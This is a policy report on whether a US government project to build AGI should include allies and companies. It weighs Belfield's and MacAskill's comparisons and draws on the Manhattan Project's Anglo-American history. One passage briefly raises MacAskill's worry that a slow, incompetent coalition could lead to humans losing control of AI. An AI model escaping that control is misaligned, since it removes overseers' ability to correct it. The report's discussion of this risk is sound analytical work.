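# A US Government Project to Build Advanced AI: Whether to Include Allies and Companies or Proceed Alone

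## The question and the terms it uses

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Congress created the USCC in 2000 as an advisory body to report each year on what trade with China means for national security, and it cannot start or fund such a program itself. Its recommendation turned an idea that AI researchers and policy analysts had been discussing into a formal proposal, and raised the practical question of who would take part. Allied governments could join or stay outside. AI companies could be partners or contractors or, at the extreme, the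 government could own them.

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists the AGI program first among 32 recommendations, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to do two things. The first is to let the executive branch sign broad, funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The second is to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. DX is the higher of two priority levels in federal rules that require suppliers to fill certain government orders first, so a DX rating on chips or electrical equipment would put the project's orders ahead of other customers' orders.

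So the plan includes companies from the start, as contractors, and neither action has the government owning a laboratory. Commissioner Michael Kuiken confirmed this reading in an interview with Axios (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025), saying that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, instead describes the proposal as "a centralized, state-led effort" that coordinates private initiatives. This description goes further than the two actions do, probably because of the words "Manhattan Project".

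The AGI recommendation does not mention allies. This is a little odd, because the same commissioners wanted the government to act "unilaterally or with key international partners" in their recommendation on quantum technology, and they credited the current advantage in advanced chips to "the United States and like-minded countries". They may have wanted a purely American project, or they may not have considered the question.

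### Two choices inside one question

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that people have repeatedly asked him, "When the USA does a Manhattan Project for AI, should it include its allies?" He treats this as two questions: whether the United States should include its allies or go it alone, and whether the project should be a public-private partnership or state-run.

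The phrasing he was given makes the two easy to confuse. "Manhattan Project" suggests soldiers, secrecy and government laboratories, so someone who answers "yes, include the allies" may have accepted a state-run project without noticing. The phrasing also begins with "when", which leaves out the question of whether the project should exist.

A national project is one that the US government directs without allied members, whatever role companies play. A joint project is also US-led, but allied governments are members with agreed contributions and rights. In a state-run project, the government owns the facilities, employs the staff and makes the decisions. In a public-private partnership, companies invest and keep ownership and profits, while the government contributes money, powers or security in return for agreed control. Both national and joint projects can be either state-run or public-private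 partnerships, which gives four combinations.

The USCC's contracts create a national project that companies carry out. The nearest published example of a national project under state control is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. In it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that leading scientists will come to agree that AGI is near and that a government project will follow, as happened with the atomic bomb. The chapter is more a prediction than a design, so its place in the grid is approximate. Belfield explores a joint project that includes companies, which he calls a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". The best example of a joint project that governments run themselves is the International Space Station, a project outside AI that the space agencies of the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Russia operate together.

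| | Companies as contractors or partners | State-run |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies (USCC, proposed) | Government project on the model of the atomic bomb (Situational Awareness, predicted) |
| United States with allies | US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership (Belfield, proposed) | International Space Station (real, but civilian and with Russia as a member) |

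The space station is an awkward precedent for AI because, as Belfield points out, it is mainly a scientific venture with little military use, like the physics laboratory CERN. Governments share such ventures more readily than they share weapons or intelligence. The wartime Manhattan Project is hard to place in the grid because British and Canadian scientists worked on it but, by Belfield's account, their governments had no part in its decisions.

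The columns are also harder to separate than the rows, because government control over companies comes in degrees, while a country either is a member or isn't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, for example, calls for the government to compel the heads of the leading companies to cooperate in a joint public-private venture overseen by embedded officials. This is much more forceful than a contract, but the companies would remain companies. Nationalization, in which the government takes ownership and control of a company, with or without payment, goes further. Centralization, the merging of several leading developers into one project, is separate from the degree of control, because a government could bring it about by contract or by takeover.

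### What such a project would build

A modern AI model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called model weights. To set these weights, a developer has thousands of specialized chips process a very large body of text, images and other data for months, gradually adjusting the weights to improve the model's outputs. This process is called a training run. The building that houses the chips is called a data center or, when the chips work as one machine, a compute cluster.

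Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase. He cites an estimate that another increase of the same size, to 2 × 10²⁹, is possible by 2030. His whole analysis assumes that more computing power will keep producing more capable models.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training run, so a project that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on a cluster could lose the result through one theft. The think tank RAND grades protection for weights from SL1, enough against amateurs, to SL5, meant to hold against the most capable states. The cluster is still needed after training, because running a model for many users also takes large numbers of chips.

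AGI is the least settled of the terms. The commissioners define it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but also say that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These thresholds differ, because a system could equal a competent professional in every field and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematician alive. This matters for a public program because Congress would be funding a race with no agreed endpoint. Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* reports that some policy analysts have suggested a narrower target as a preliminary stage, which a government could at least try to measure. The target is AI that fully automates machine learning research and makes it ten times as productive. Belfield avoids the problem by using "advanced AI" to mean the most capable systems at any time,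 up to and including AGI.

### Why a state project is conceivable

Governments do not normally propose to take charge of software. Two features of AI development, its cost and its visibility, make this case different.

In 2024, Belfield estimated that a leading training run cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the hardware's price that the run uses up, and that the cluster it ran on cost roughly ten times as much. If past trends continued, he wrote, a single run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The data center for a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (a leading Nvidia chip of the time) and 5 gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses. He thought the largest companies might manage this by risking the whole company, but that a trillion-dollar cluster would likely need a state.

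Companies have since found more money than that argument implies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology firms will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. That spending is spread across several firms and many sites, so it doesn't show that one firm could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. But the claim that only a government can afford one is a weaker reason for a state project than it was in 2024.

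The argument from visibility has held up better. A cluster that draws gigawatts cannot be hidden from the government of the country it stands in, and very few organizations can build one. Belfield counts five to ten companies that matter. He adds that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas goods on the international control list for nuclear exports have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A government that wanted to guard, license, supply or take over AI development could therefore identify the companies and sites involved. Most of these are in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But much of the supply chain behind those clusters runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so even someone who would rather the United States went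 alone has to consider allies.

All this depends on Belfield's assumption about computing power. He says his scenarios would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, if better algorithms cut the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave some reason to doubt the assumption in early 2025, when its capabilities and low development cost shocked financial markets (Ferguson, 2025). Ferguson drew the opposite lesson and called for a public-private mobilization on the scale of the Manhattan Project to keep the democratic economies ahead.

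### The main positions

People who disagree about a Manhattan Project for AI mostly hold some version of one of these views:

- A national race: the United States should build AGI first, without allied members, using its own companies.
- A US-led joint project: democratic allies should share the costs, supply what they have and receive agreed rights.
- Regulated private development: companies should go on building, and governments should set rules and test the results.
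- A project that includes China: the rivals should build together, so that neither has to race the other.
- No project: governments should not try to build AGI, and for some who hold this view nobody should.

The USCC's proposal is the clearest official statement of the national race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, examines how such a project could be set up and secured. Its account of the security holes that would have to be closed first is sobering even for supporters. Sympathizers also disagree about which model to follow. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) want American leadership in AGI but consider the Manhattan Project too narrow a model. They prefer the Apollo moon program, which they see as an effort of the whole society.

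Belfield's partnership is the most detailed version of the joint project used in this report. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, also wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead in AI and to use that lead for global security and prosperity, though allied leadership does not require a shared laboratory. Belfield calls a project that includes both the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI is too useful to militaries and the risk of espionage and model theft is very high.

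Opponents of any project attack the premise of a race. On the day the USCC's report came out, the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the commissioners were calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". An essay at Common Dreams rejects the Manhattan Project as a model altogether and questions what the winner of a race would gain. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, makes the related argument that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Someone could accept her argument and still want a different kind of government project.

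There is also a case for not choosing yet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND paper that advises the United States to keep its options open because too much about the path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is unknown. The paper recommends spending money now on safety research, ways to see who holds how much computing power, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. Most of that would be useful under any of the five views.

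### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

No US government project to build AGI appears in the news coverage up to late 2026, though this could change quickly. The nearest federal program is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims at scientific research. Policy looks most like private development with light and largely voluntary oversight. In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In November the Justice Department added a task force against misuse and foreign interference, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched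 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche's promise that development will "continue to be powered by American innovators". The USCC's 2026 report urges Congress to deepen cooperation with allies, above all in the Indo-Pacific, according to UDN's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), but this is general advice about China and Taiwan and does not settle whether an AGI project should include allies. The leading AI companies have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee should first meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have done so, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

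## Setting the criteria and comparing the options

To compare ways the United States could build advanced AI, Belfield names seven properties that a good project should have and ranks three options on each, with 1 as the best rank. The options are private development by large technology companies, a national project, and his US-led partnership with allies and companies.

| Criterion | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
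|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Guards, staff checks and computer defenses stop others from stealing the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the AI until rigorous tests show that it is safe and does what its developers intend | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that tempts developers to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
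| Peaceful | Little risk of instability or war, for instance with a state that feels threatened | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Little risk that those who run the AI use it to control others or weaken democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | A reasonable chance that the project comes about | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Companies come last on the first three criteria. Belfield argues that a private firm would make decisions for all of humanity with little guarantee that it would share the gains, and that firms protect their work less well than states do. Competitors, shareholders and limited cash also push firms to release products quickly. Companies rank first on feasibility because several are already building frontier AI.

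A national project ranks first on security because a government can impose strict checks on staff, buildings and networks. But other states may fear that the government will use its AI against them, and may respond by racing or threatening conflict. The project would also give one government great power, which it could use against its own democracy. An allied project would answer to several elected governments. Belfield expects that several decision-makers and a single shared site would make it safer and harder to abuse, and that rivals would find it less alarming. His main doubt is whether it would ever happen.

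The allied project ranks above private companies on every criterion except feasibility, and above a national project on every criterion except feasibility and security. Someone who accepts these ranks and still prefers a national project must think that feasibility and security outweigh the other five criteria.

The allied option is a public-private partnership, so moving from the national column to the allied column can add companies as well as allies. Belfield credits some of the benefits to the companies, which would demand clear terms before investing and so force more open discussion. A purely American partnership with companies might therefore have some of the same advantages. The comparison has no column for that option, which is roughly what the USCC proposed.

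### What the totals depend on

Belfield does not add up his ranks. If every criterion counts equally, the allied project does best, with the lowest total of 10, while private companies and a national project each total 16. The next step is to work out how much more one criterion would have to count to change the order.

If feasibility counts *w* times and every other criterion counts once, the totals are 15 + *w* for private companies, 14 + 2*w* for a national project and 7 + 3*w* for the allied one. Private companies catch up with the allied project when *w* is 4. The national project catches up when *w* is 7, but by then private companies are ahead of both. If only security counts *w* times, the totals are 13 + 3*w*, 15 + *w* and 8 + 2*w*, and the national project catches up with the allied one when *w* is 7.

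| What counts for more | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Feasibility, 4 times | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| Feasibility, 7 times | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| Security, 7 times | 34 | 22 | 22 |
| Feasibility and security, 4 times each | 28 | 25 | 25 |

Giving extra weight to feasibility alone favors private companies, never a national project. A national project comes out ahead only if security gets a heavy weight, or if security and feasibility both get fairly heavy weights.

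The allied project looks robust in these sums, but they settle little because ranks show the order of the options and not the distances between them. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains that weights are valid only for scores that measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. With ranks, a small advantage and a large one both count as one point. On security, for instance, the gap between first and second place is probably much smaller than the gap between second and third. Belfield thinks an allied project could reassure Washington by placing its computing clusters in the United States under the protection of American agencies, whereas companies could not yet reliably keep out criminal gangs when he wrote in 2024.

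This also makes it hard to say what a weight of 7 means. A weight should reflect how far the best option improves on the worst, and how much that improvement matters. The British Treasury's supplement on the method, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of someone buying a family car, who cares a great deal about safety but should hardly let it affect the choice if all the cars are about equally safe. A president could likewise care most about security and still give it a low weight, if he believed that an allied project would leak no more than a national one.

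Overlap between the criteria is a more serious problem. The non-adversarial and peaceful criteria have identical ranks, and Belfield's reasons for them overlap, since other states that feel threatened race or threaten conflict. Racing also leads to shortcuts on safety and security, so one worry is counted several times in the total. Merging only the non-adversarial and peaceful criteria gives totals of 14, 13 and 9. Merging every set of criteria with identical ranks, which is harsher than the evidence justifies, gives 9, 8 and 7. Doubling the weight on feasibility then produces a three-way tie at 10.

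All the ranks also come from one author. The Treasury's approach is to have experts and interested parties score the options together, record where they disagree and test whether the disagreements change the result. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that AI companies open to investors from around the world would be more representative than a project owned by the United States, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. On that view, private companies and the national project should swap places on legitimacy, which would leave the allied project's total at 10. The allied project would keep its lead if the ranks changed on any one criterion, but ranking it last on two of the five criteria where it now comes first, and moving the others up a place each time, would produce a tie at 14.

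Feasibility should probably be multiplied by the combined score for the other six criteria rather than added to it, because those criteria describe how good a project would be if it existed, and feasibility is the chance that it will exist. If a joint project would do twice as much good as a national one but had half the chance of coming about, the two would have the same expected value. This is still too simple, because a failed attempt also has consequences. Failure might do little harm if companies simply carried on while governments negotiated, but it might leave everyone worse off if the attempt alarmed China or delayed better security.

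Finally, ranks are relative. The option ranked first on safety is rated safer than the other two, but it may still not be safe enough. Under the Treasury supplement, officials discard any option that fails a minimum standard before weighing the rest. Someone who opposes all AGI projects could accept all of Belfield's ranks and still reject all three options.

### MacAskill's comparison

The philosopher William MacAskill compares a similar set of options without ranking or weighting them. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he considers a project that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. He focuses on coalitions of democracies that include the United States, so his subject is close to Belfield's. However, his definition of AGI is more demanding than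 most, since it requires AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the best human experts.

| Compared with | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | More limits on any one country and so less risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship; more legitimacy; a better chance of formal benefit-sharing; perhaps a larger lead, with more room to pause and less pressure to build dangerous military systems | More bureaucracy, which could let competitors overtake it or cause disastrous mistakes; more participants, which could make security harder |
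| Private companies under regulation | A better chance of a monopoly on AGI, which could reduce racing and leave time to manage risks; perhaps better security through government involvement | More centralization, which could lead to abuse of power and less innovation |
| A UN-led global project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less danger of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; a smaller chance of including China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

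Both authors think that a coalition of democracies would be more legitimate than the United States alone and would make it harder for one government to abuse AI. They expect pooled resources to give the coalition a larger lead, which it could use to proceed more cautiously, but they accept that more members could weaken security.

Belfield and MacAskill disagree about how well a coalition would work. Belfield ranks it first on safety because several decision-makers would check one another. MacAskill worries that it could be slow and incompetent, and that incompetence could lead to humans losing control of the AI. They also differ on private companies. Belfield thinks companies lack good defenses against misuse, and ranks them below the allied project. MacAskill lists abuse of power as a danger of the international project when he compares it with regulated companies. This is probably because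 MacAskill has in mind several firms, each limited by the others and by the law, while Belfield is rating corporate projects much as they stand.

MacAskill's view of private companies also depends on how fast AI improves. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Rose Hadshar consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The first project to get there might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice. A company's AI would by default obey its chief executive or its board, and neither has any experience of limiting political power. This scenario therefore favors a project led by several democratic governments, though MacAskill and Hadshar say they are weighing only this scenario and not giving an overall verdict.

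Belfield and MacAskill's agreement is some evidence for a joint project, but neither is sure of his conclusion, which makes the evidence weaker. Belfield says that the field has no consensus and that he wants to contribute to the debate, not resolve it. MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable of the feasible options. He has become more doubtful since writing the note because he now gives more weight to a milder intelligence explosion and to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI do what its developers intend. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the group does not currently plan to take most of this research further.

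### What a decision-maker has to settle first

**What is the project for?** The USCC wants the United States to win a race to AGI. Winning is not one of Belfield's seven criteria, but he argues separately that allies would give the project a clear lead. A government that mainly wants to beat China will value speed and secrecy, and will see sharing access as a concession it makes to get the allies' help. One that mainly fears dictatorship will want allies with enough influence to stop the United States, because allies that are only consulted would be a weak safeguard.

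MacAskill is unusually explicit about his priorities. Political feasibility comes first, then at least a short monopoly on AGI development, then preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence. Benefits for countries outside the project and avoiding irreversible decisions come after these. He would accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers were better able to stop and start work on it. Someone who wants to delay AGI as long as possible would reject that trade, and with it part of his case for a larger, better-funded project.

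Measurements from 2026 conflict on the size of the American lead in AI. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and concluded that China was losing ground. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

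Estimates of the lead conflict partly because they use different measures, and a small gap in test scores can take months to close. But even an eight-month lead is probably shorter than the time governments would need to negotiate and build a joint project. This is a strong reason not to halt American companies' work during the talks. It is a weaker reason against holding the talks, because a coalition that controlled more of the chip supply might be able to lengthen the lead.

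**How much time is there?** Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build, though he believes governments have already taken the first steps. Bostrom gives speed more weight. He tentatively prefers government-regulated companies with shareholders worldwide, partly because governments could start moving toward that model immediately, an advantage he considers greatest if AGI is near.

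Beliefs about timing also change what governments will agree to. MacAskill describes two situations. In the first, American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, so sharing the cost is an important reason to include allies. In the second, they expect an intelligence explosion. They would pay far more to go alone, but allies who feared losing all their power would also try harder to join, perhaps by withholding the machines that make advanced chips. He thinks the first situation is more likely, but that an international project is more likely to come about in the second. The political will for a joint project may therefore appear only when little time remains to design one, which is his main reason for working out the details in advance.

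## How the original Manhattan Project used allies and companies

The Manhattan Project grew out of British research, and private companies built and ran most of its plants. Belfield still treats it as the extreme case of a closed national project, in which "no decision-making or access was given to allies". The wartime documents support his claim about access to the bomb, but less clearly support his claim about decisions.

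The Manhattan Project is also a more useful precedent than the usual story suggests, because the United States tried both including and excluding Britain. It cut Britain off in early 1943, let it back in that August, and cut it off again in 1946.

### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. The smaller amount would be enough to explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of scientists, known as MAUD. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, but might need more resources than Britain had. Churchill then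 approved a secret bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys.

Britain was ahead of the United States at this point. When the physicist John Cockcroft visited in 1940, he found the American work smaller and slower than Britain's. Britain sent over MAUD's findings, but the chairman of the American uranium committee locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, who had given Frisch and Peierls the problem, discovered this when he flew over in August 1941. He lobbied American physicists until they took the bomb seriously. In October President Roosevelt approved a larger program and wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly.

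Churchill took until December to reply to what was probably the best offer Britain ever had, and his officials held back, citing doubts about American security. After Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war, American spending on research and development rose to about twenty times the British level, £8.75 million a year against £430,000. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger.

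In October 1942, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, persuaded Roosevelt to build the bomb without Britain. Secretary of War Henry Stimson reasoned that the United States was doing 90 percent of the work and should share no more than it had to. In December, Roosevelt limited the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project.

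The exchange collapsed in early 1943. The Americans withheld what they knew about plutonium, heavy water (used in some reactors) and bomb design. The British stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything. This left an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal without the data it needed to design reactors, and American teams without British specialists they had relied on.

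British officials estimated that building their own bomb would take about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and that a uranium plant alone might cost £50 million. They saw little chance of finishing before the war in Europe ended, and unanimously recommended trying again for a deal with the Americans. By March Bush and Conant had also come to accept some cooperation, but they wanted only a few people, above all James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. The terms that followed reflected Britain's much greater need for a deal.

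### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Its preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gives two reasons for it: pooling "all available British and American brains and resources" might produce a bomb sooner, and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste scarce resources. The two leaders agreed that:

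- neither country would use the bomb against the other;
- neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent;
- neither would pass information about it to anyone else without the other's consent;
- the American president would decide on what terms Britain could use atomic energy commercially after the war;
- a Combined Policy Committee would oversee the joint work.

The commercial clause amounted to an American veto, because Churchill gave up any industrial interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just", as Arneson later reminded his colleagues in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State*. American officials wanted the clause because the director of Tube Alloys, Wallace Akers, came from the chemical company ICI, and they suspected that he was collecting American know-how for a British nuclear industry. They also kept him off the committee's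 technical subcommittee. The involvement of a British company thus made Washington trust Britain less. Belfield's partnership could run into the same suspicion, since it would include both allied governments and allied companies.

The rules on sharing information had three levels. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could share fully with people who worked on the same part of the problem. The committee had to approve, case by case, any sharing of information about the design, construction and operation of large plants. British scientists could therefore learn a good deal about how a bomb worked but much less about the factories that made its explosive material. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, used the vaguer passages in the rules to keep British access to information about the factories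 limited.

The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed the agreement. It did little to manage the project. It met eight times in its first two years, and Stimson learned that he was its chairman on the morning of the first meeting. It did set the rules for exchanging information and approve a reactor in Canada. Britain and Canada paid for the reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water. From June 1944 a subsidiary body, the Combined Development Trust, bought uranium ore for the partners.

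British scientists worked at the main American sites. Chadwick led the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and four members of his team ran research groups there. Other British scientists advised on the uranium plants, and Britain supplied powdered nickel for one of the plants. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union while he worked there.

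Groves later called the British contribution helpful but not vital, though he doubted that there would have been a bomb to drop on Hiroshima without Britain's active interest. Both can be true, because the most valuable British contribution was probably the work of 1940 and 1941, which convinced the Americans that a bomb was practical. Britain had already given them that work by the time of the Quebec Agreement, so it could no longer use it to bargain.

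Membership also restricted Britain's dealings with other countries. In 1944 the Americans learned that Britain had promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. They objected that this broke the clause on third parties, and Britain went back on its promise.

### What the right of consent was worth

Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan, as *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need to know its views. Churchill approved a text in the first days of July, and Wilson informed the committee at the Pentagon on 4 July. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), the members "took note" that the two governments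 had agreed on the use of the weapon by the United States. A footnote by the department's editors confirms that the Quebec Agreement required British concurrence. The consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets.

On paper, then, Belfield's statement is wrong, because an ally had a veto over the project's most important decision and the Americans asked for its agreement before acting. *What's the context* (2015), a post by the UK Government's historians, describes the rule the same way but adds that the British did not intend to oppose the decision.

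The historian Ruane, in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*, thinks the veto had very little value. By June 1945 the Americans had already chosen the first target on their own. British officials had also learned through a back channel that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor, and that hardly anyone in Washington knew of a second agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had signed at Hyde Park in September 1944. Ruane therefore calls the American request for consent "more a diplomatic courtesy" than the recognition of an obligation. President Truman wrote in his memoirs, in a passage quoted in the US State Department's *Editor’s Note*, that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb "was up to me". A history published by the US Army also attributes the decision to him.

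But a veto is hard to judge when nobody tries to use it. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, held that the British government stayed quiet because it knew its opinion hardly mattered. Hymans disagrees, and shows that several of the few British officials who knew about the bomb wanted to object but Churchill stopped them.

In March 1944 Anderson wrote to Churchill that the world would have either international control of atomic energy or an arms race with the Soviet Union. He asked permission to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" in the margin, and refused again in April. Anderson and his allies arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to put the case to Churchill in May, which went badly, and to Roosevelt in August, which seemed to go well. But at Hyde Park the following month, the two leaders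 rejected international control and considered using the bomb on Japan. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, later went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. When Clement Attlee replaced Churchill as prime minister, days before Hiroshima, he knew "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

Hymans believes that Britain still had considerable influence in the spring and summer of 1944, when American thinking was unsettled. His evidence shows that Churchill never tested Britain's veto, but not that the veto would have held. Even Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and one of the officials with doubts, thought by March 1945 that Britain could no longer intervene in the American debate. A British refusal that July might have caused delay and embarrassment, but the United States had the bombs, aircraft and bases, and would probably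 have gone ahead.

A more accurate version of Belfield's statement is that Britain had a formal veto and seats on a committee, used the seats mostly for secondary matters, and had almost no influence over the use of the bomb. Britain was partly to blame, because a right of consent is a weak check if only the ally's leader and a handful of advisers know it exists.

### The cut-off of 1946 and what it cost

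At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed to continue "full collaboration" after the defeat of Japan, for military and commercial purposes, until both governments decided to end it. The American copy of the agreement then disappeared because someone misfiled it among Roosevelt's papers, apparently believing that Tube Alloys had to do with naval guns or boiler tubes. The British sent a photocopy in July 1945, but Groves questioned whether it was genuine.

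In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a new memorandum in favor of "full and effective cooperation", but they turned out to mean different things by it. Attlee asked for help with a plant to produce plutonium, the other explosive material for bombs, arguing that Britain had given up its own work during the war for the joint effort. According to Arneson, Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science, not plant designs. American officials also disliked the idea of a plutonium plant in a country so exposed to attack.

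Congress settled the argument without knowing about the wartime promises. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. It barred the government from giving allies information on nuclear weapons and materials, which ended the partnership after just under three years. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

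The exclusion delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test. British scientists returning from the Manhattan Project knew a great deal, but they had gaps in important areas such as working with plutonium metal. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because Britain still had to build the plants while recovering from the war.

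The clearest disadvantage for the United States was having to share uranium. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the United States and Britain split new ore equally. Arneson writes that Britain accumulated far more than it needed while the American program ran short. Washington reopened negotiations in November 1947, and most of its aims concerned ore. The settlement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the British right of consent. The United States then received most of the available ore. Britain regained an exchange of information in nine areas, though the Americans interpreted those areas more narrowly than the British would have liked.

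Britain thus recovered some access when it held a material the Americans needed, and much more after it had built its own weapons. In 1958 Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored their nuclear cooperation. By then Britain had spent a decade duplicating American work.

Someone who favors a national AI project can fairly reply that the United States lost little by excluding Britain. It had the bomb first, and it resolved the ore dispute, an irritation, in 18 months. Exclusion seems to have hurt Britain much more, but it did not keep Britain from getting the bomb.

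### Government plants, private operators

The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Over 90 percent of the money went to building plants and producing uranium-235 and plutonium. The government owned the plants and everything they produced. It did not have the people to build or run the plants, so it hired companies, usually on contracts that paid all their costs plus a fixed fee. These companies therefore did not risk their own money and could not increase their profit by spending more.

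| Operator | Site | Work |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Hanford, Washington | Made plutonium in reactors and separated it chemically |
| Union Carbide | K-25 plant, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers |
| Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak | Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separated uranium-235 with large electromagnets |
| University of California | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designed and assembled the bombs |

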